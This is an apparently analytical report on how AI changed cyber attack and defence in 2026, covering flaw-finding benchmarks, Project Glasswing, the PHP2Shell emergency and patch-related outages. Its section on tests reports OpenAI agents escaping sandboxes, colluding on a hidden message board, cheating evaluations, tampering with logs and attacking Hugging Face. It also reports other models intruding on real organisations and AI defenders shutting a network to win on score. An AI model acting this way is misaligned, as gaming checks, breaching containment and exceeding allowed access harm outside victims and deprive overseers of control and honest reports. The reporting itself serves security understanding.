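The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested how well automatic systems could both find and repair software flaws. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code from widely used free software, in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and repaired 11. The average task cost about $152, close to the price of one of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks, although each task covered a piece of software, not a whole network.

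BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford University researchers, measured attack and defence on the same 40 real flaws. OpenAI's coding agent repaired 90% of the flaws when the researchers told it what was wrong, but wrote working attacks for 32.5%. It succeeded 5% of the time when it had to find flaws itself, though Project Glasswing shows how much AI has since improved at this. The repair score leaves out the work of getting repairs onto users' machines, so it may make the defenders' position look better than it is.

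Suppose a developer takes two weeks to write a patch and the average user takes another 60 days to install it. If AI cuts the writing to an hour, the total falls from 74 days to 60, or by about a fifth. Writing patches faster helps more with online services, where the developer can protect every customer at once by updating its own servers.

Defenders can also use AI to look for configuration mistakes in their own systems. In July 2026 AISI let agents running on several frontier models search a test copy of its research platform. Every model found problems worth fixing, so even organisations without access to the latest model could benefit. But one basic commercial alert system, set up exactly as on the live platform, flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, so it might also have missed a criminal using similar agents.

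AI may be less reliable at investigating an intrusion than at finding flaws. Investigators must pick out a few signs of an intruder from a large amount of normal activity. If 100,000 events a day include ten caused by an intruder, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal events will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. *LEGION* (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work in simulated companies and found that they failed in different ways from people. The high cost of running the agents limited how many companies and models it could test, and a larger comparison with human investigators was still under way. The results so far support keeping people involved, but they don't measure how far AI lags behind human investigators.

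### AI attackers against AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran one of the few tests in which an AI attacker faced an active AI defender on a realistic network. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to collect flags from a network of six machines and another of 30. The researchers then added defenders, also Opus 4.6, which could change settings, watch for intruders and respond to them.

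| Defence | Flags lost on 6 machines | Cost of defence | Flags lost on 30 machines | Cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | None | 20 of 30 | None |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | 18 to 21 of 30 | $1.85 to $2.30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | $11 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | $2.81 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

Guarding one machine achieved little because the attacker could use the same weakness on another. A single agent with control of every machine did as well as 30 separate agents, at about a fiftieth of the cost. This favours organisations that manage their computers centrally.

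The defenders achieved their complete success on the larger network by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A hospital or bank would regard that as a disaster in itself, but the score counted only the flags, so the defenders lost no points for shutting the network down.

Two tests on more elaborate networks gave mixed results. The defenders had 30 minutes to prepare, administrators' passwords and a full description of the network. In a military scenario, the attacker took over none of the 16 machines, after previously taking over all of them. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its earlier speed and reduced the number of machines the attacker took over by 45%.

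A smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers collected no flags when attacking the two simpler networks, but it defended them as well as Opus 4.6 did. Fixing known weaknesses may therefore take less skill than exploiting them, which would help organisations that cannot afford a frontier model. On the company network, though, the smaller model failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as when there was no defender.

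*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that attack and defence will keep pace because both can use the same improving models. The experiment gives only limited support for this. Its main attacker, Opus 4.6, was much weaker than the Astra models, and some of the defenders' best results came from correcting basic mistakes such as default passwords. Zero Energy already followed many standard practices, and the Astra models still got through. The tests don't show whether an Astra defender would stop an Astra attacker. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the security company behind the smaller model, which gives them an interest in its success.

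An earlier study tested AI attackers and defenders in a simpler contest and found no statistically significant difference in their performance. This is evidence against a large advantage for attackers in that contest, but a small study can miss a real difference.

A more informative test would give both sides the same model and budget, make the defender keep the company's services running, and repeat the contest with each new generation of models. If defenders lost fewer machines with each generation, faster AI development would look better for security. AISI plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges.

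Even that test would leave out much of what slows defenders down. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a server, but a company that gives an agent control of every machine, as the cheapest defence in the experiment required, risks stopping its own business. The company may first need approval from managers, suppliers and regulators, none of whom are included in simulated networks.

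### Attack ability and the time to respond

AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

Progress then sped up further. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could manage tasks that take people 16 minutes. With a doubling every 4.7 months, reaching eight-hour tasks would have taken about 23 months. Within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. The exact rate is uncertain because six tasks are a small sample and experts estimated many of the human times instead of measuring them.

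The table shows how much the length of these tasks would grow during several undertakings if either of AISI's estimated rates continued. AISI does not present its trend as a forecast.

| Undertaking | Time | Growth if length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks as fast as the Washington naval conference | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Building a range like Zero Energy | 5 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
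| Protecting weights from top-priority state attacks by the end of 2028 | 2 years | 8 times | 34 times |
| Talks as slow as SALT I | 2.5 years | 13 times | 83 times |

Large repair programmes have to keep up with the same growth. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). Disconnecting a system that doesn't need to be online is often quicker than repairing it, so it is a sensible first step.

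If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, one comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra will become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. An international agreement is unlikely to restrain the developers of open-weight models by then, so defenders should plan for attackers with Astra's present abilities.

An agreement has a better chance of delaying future abilities. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI launched it within a week. If Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait also applied to general release, defenders with early access would have two or three months with each model before its launch. That is long enough to disconnect exposed systems and install urgent patches, but not to replace a hospital's old computers.

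## How cyber-defence has held up in practice

In 2026 the defenders of real networks had to keep services running while AI found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

### Early access to strong models

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, but not to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but such a large difference is further evidence against Bianco's claim that newer models add only a little.

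Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. By early June, maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies fixed their own code much faster. Business customers of an Anthropic security tool, using a different Claude model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

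*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scans had produced 26,153 findings by September. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 of them fixed, while its public ledger listed only 202. Even the higher figure amounts to only about 108 fixes a month since early June. If nine in ten findings are real, as Anthropic's early checks suggest, fixing the rest at that rate would take about 18 years. Many of the flaws are minor, and the rate will probably rise, but the defenders' head start was much shorter than 18 years. Lambert judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had already reached Mythos Preview's level by the autumn, when maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of the findings.

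The flaws may also be less serious than Anthropic's first announcements implied. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but these figures come from Anthropic's own ledger. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* disputes that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but publishing totals that don't match is harder to justify.

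Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and health-care providers, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Most organisations still had no direct access. A small clinic without access benefits only if a participant fixes software the clinic uses and the clinic installs the fix. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed, which would help the clinic more than another model that finds flaws.

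### The PHP emergency

An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in.

A security audit had found one of the two PHP flaws in 2024, before AI-assisted reviews of the code, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. PHP's developers knew of no way to use it to take over a server, and every fix they considered risked breaking other software, so work on it repeatedly stalled. On 11 August 2026, after the AI-assisted reviews, a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws and made clear how dangerous they were. Fixing them then became the top priority.

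OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same two flaws in their own audits. This suggests that attackers with similar AI tools would often find the flaws that defenders fix, contrary to Rescorla's view. They could also find a flaw while defenders are still preparing the fix.

Repairing the flaws took 71 days from Calif's report. The finders and the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, tried to keep them secret during that time, but rumours spread on social media two days before the release. Calif then published a demonstration video by mistake. The software company Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released it to its own users early, so attackers could study it while everyone else waited. A forum user who broke the embargo said they had not known about it. The foundation brought its release forward by a day, to 21 October.

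Some defences worked before the official fix. A filter from the security company CrowdSec, which stopped malicious requests from reaching PHP, was running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the fix, according to the company's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). Companies and governments also took hundreds of websites offline, and some Japanese banks disconnected theirs. This protected the sites but made their services unavailable.

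Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). By 26 October, one research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 internet addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers set up to be easy targets, but nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation. Two days later, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) listed two successes in 209,276 attempts against its own decoys, or about one in 100,000.

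The success rate seems to have been low mainly because the flaws were hard to exploit. Germany's cybersecurity agency found them more complicated to use than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria wrote that defenders had been lucky so far. Trail of Bits reportedly had an attack that worked against ordinary server settings but did not release it. If criminals had developed the same attack in the first week, the success rate could have been much higher.

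A flaw found three months earlier, which was easier to exploit, shows what could have happened. CyberInsider reports that a researcher at Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over websites built with WordPress, the most popular website software. WordPress released a fix on 17 July and sent it to many sites automatically, but Searchlight Cyber says that millions of sites remained vulnerable, and CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* (2026) reports confirmed attacks within three days. In both cases AI helped defenders find the flaw first, but this prevented serious harm only where defenders could install the fix before attackers could use the flaw.

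In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted to the PHP flaws. Some sites probably stayed offline longer than necessary. But on 21 October their owners could not know how long a working attack would take to appear, so the absence of known break-ins doesn't show that disconnecting was a mistake.

### Outages during the rush to patch

Within one week in mid-November 2026, failures at several large American organisations interrupted email, banking and air travel. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by an attack. A more plausible connection is that many organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found.

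| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause | Evidence of a link to security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and office software | Defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer | Purpose of the fix unknown |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Flights nationwide, for over four hours | Network malfunction | None specific |
| JPMorgan Chase | Payments | Software bug | Anonymous reports about banks |
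| Apple | App Store and other services | Internal update | None specific |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance | Statement by the director of national intelligence |

The evidence that patching caused outages is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did not restart properly after technicians patched them in response to the PHP alert. This is compatible with the NSA's own explanation of maintenance, which normally includes installing patches. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed rushed fixes for that week's outages. This evidence is second-hand, and bank executives may prefer to blame a flood of patches rather than their own mistakes.

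Old systems probably also contributed to at least one failure. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, called the aviation agency's systems ancient (McMillan, 2026, *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*).

More patches would cause more failures even if organisations handled each one as carefully as before. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose each fix has one chance in 1,000 of causing a serious failure. The chance of at least one such failure would be 16% with 170 fixes and 75% with 1,400. It would be higher if staff also spent less time testing each fix.

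Faulty security updates caused trouble before AI increased their number. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the damage was worse because the update reached so many machines at once. Organisations can limit such damage by installing a fix on a few machines first, but testing also gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. On 17 November, the day the NSA's network failed, US authorities urged organisations to immediately install another fix, for a flaw in the programming language Java that Calif had found with AI.

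### A flaw found before anyone depended on it

Defenders did best in 2026 when they found a weakness before people started using the technology. HAWK is a digital signature method, designed to resist attack by quantum computers, that lets recipients check who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

In July, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Each additional bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

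HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. No one was using HAWK yet, so attackers gained nothing from the publication. If the weakness had been found after banks and governments had adopted HAWK, replacing it could have taken years. AI review is therefore especially valuable for new software and standards, but most software that attackers target is already in use.

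### Attacks by AI agents during tests

The Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI while the company was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

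OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Willison recounts that about 1,200 of them still communicated through a message board they had set up on a server for software packages, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to get a better score in the test. Greenblatt writes that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any of its tasks, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, including by tampering with logs. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

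Ordinary defences helped only partly. OpenAI's separation of the agents failed because they could all use the same server. Hugging Face's security alarms went off, but the agents were active in its systems for four and a half days. Investigators later used its logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which helps with repairing the damage and preventing a repeat, but thieves could have copied a great deal of data in four and a half days.

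The agents did not set out to steal data or cause lasting damage, so the incident doesn't show how much harm a hostile group of similar agents could do.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, other companies reported intrusions during their own tests.

| Developer | Outside targets | How the model reached them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | Real organisations' systems | Test environment connected to the internet by mistake |
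| AISI, testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Systems on the live internet | AISI had deliberately allowed internet access |
| Meta | One company | During a test |
| Google | Three companies | During a test |

The reports on Meta and Google come from CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

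Anthropic found the first three cases when it reviewed records of past tests, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). This suggests that the three organisations had either missed the intrusions or not traced them to Anthropic. The company's first search, which used AI agents to examine 141,000 records, missed a fourth case even though Anthropic had complete records of what its models did. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Victims usually have less information than Anthropic had, because they see only their own side of an attack.

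Testers had told the models in Anthropic's four cases that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they were doing. An agent trying to avoid detection would have been harder to find.

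A simple check of the network connection would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, whose agents broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be closed. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This supports Amodei's argument that developers need time to work on the agents' behaviour as well as on the networks around them.

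Known incidents don't show how often attacks succeed or fail, because companies have mostly disclosed the ones that worked. If agents had tried and failed to break into 100 other organisations, the public would probably not have heard about it. Disclosure is also largely voluntary. Platformer points out that no US law required OpenAI to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack.

### Criminals and spies

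People have used AI agents in real attacks since at least September 2025, when Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people made the main decisions. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers.

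Anthropic could detect that campaign because the group used its service, and Anthropic closed the accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers other operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and fraud. As open-weight models improve, a smaller share of attacks will pass through a company that can detect and stop them.

Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using AI agents to turn security patches into attacks, as Ament and colleagues had done with Firefox. McMillan reports that companies that help attack victims were so busy that they were turning some away.

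Nobody has a reliable count of how many attacks in 2026 used AI. Investigators can rarely tell from a break-in whether a person or a model wrote the commands, and each AI company can see only its own customers' activity. In November an intruder broke into an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information, but the public account did not identify the intruder or mention AI.

The most skilled intrusions may go unrecorded for months. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and spent about nine months inside US government networks before a security company noticed. An equally skilled AI-assisted operation that began in the summer of 2026 might still be undiscovered in December. Installing updates quickly also carries a risk, because the SolarWinds customers who did so let the spies in.

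Attackers have not yet had general access to a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. The lack of a known catastrophe so far is therefore reassuring about earlier models, but it is little evidence of how well defenders would cope if criminals had an Astra-level model.

### Who cannot patch

Even before AI increased the number of patches, organisations took weeks or months to install urgent ones. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they needed about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8% remained after a year. At that pace, at least 96% of systems would still be exposed to an attack that began three days after a fix, as the WordPress attacks did. Automatic updates can be much faster, but many systems can't use them.

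Some systems never receive a fix. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on old versions that the developers no longer fix. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the patch. PHP also runs the control pages of old routers and storage devices, whose owners may not know they are running it. Sanabria considers these devices low-risk as long as outsiders can't reach them.

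Hospitals often can't update a scanner without the manufacturer's approval, and they can't easily switch it off while patients are waiting. In 2017 WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, although Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier. Many of the affected computers ran a version of Windows that could have installed the fix.

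Small firms often have nobody responsible for installing updates. A firm that rents its website from a hosting company may be safe without doing anything, because the host can update thousands of sites at once. A firm that runs its own old server has no such help and may not learn of an emergency until the server stops working.

Factories, waterworks and power stations use controllers that can remain in service for 20 years or more, sometimes longer than their manufacturers support them. An operator that stops its machinery for maintenance once a year may have to wait up to 12 months to install a fix, longer than any of the estimates of the defenders' head start. Meanwhile, the operator can disconnect the controller from the internet or place a filter in front of it, as some website owners did during the PHP emergency.
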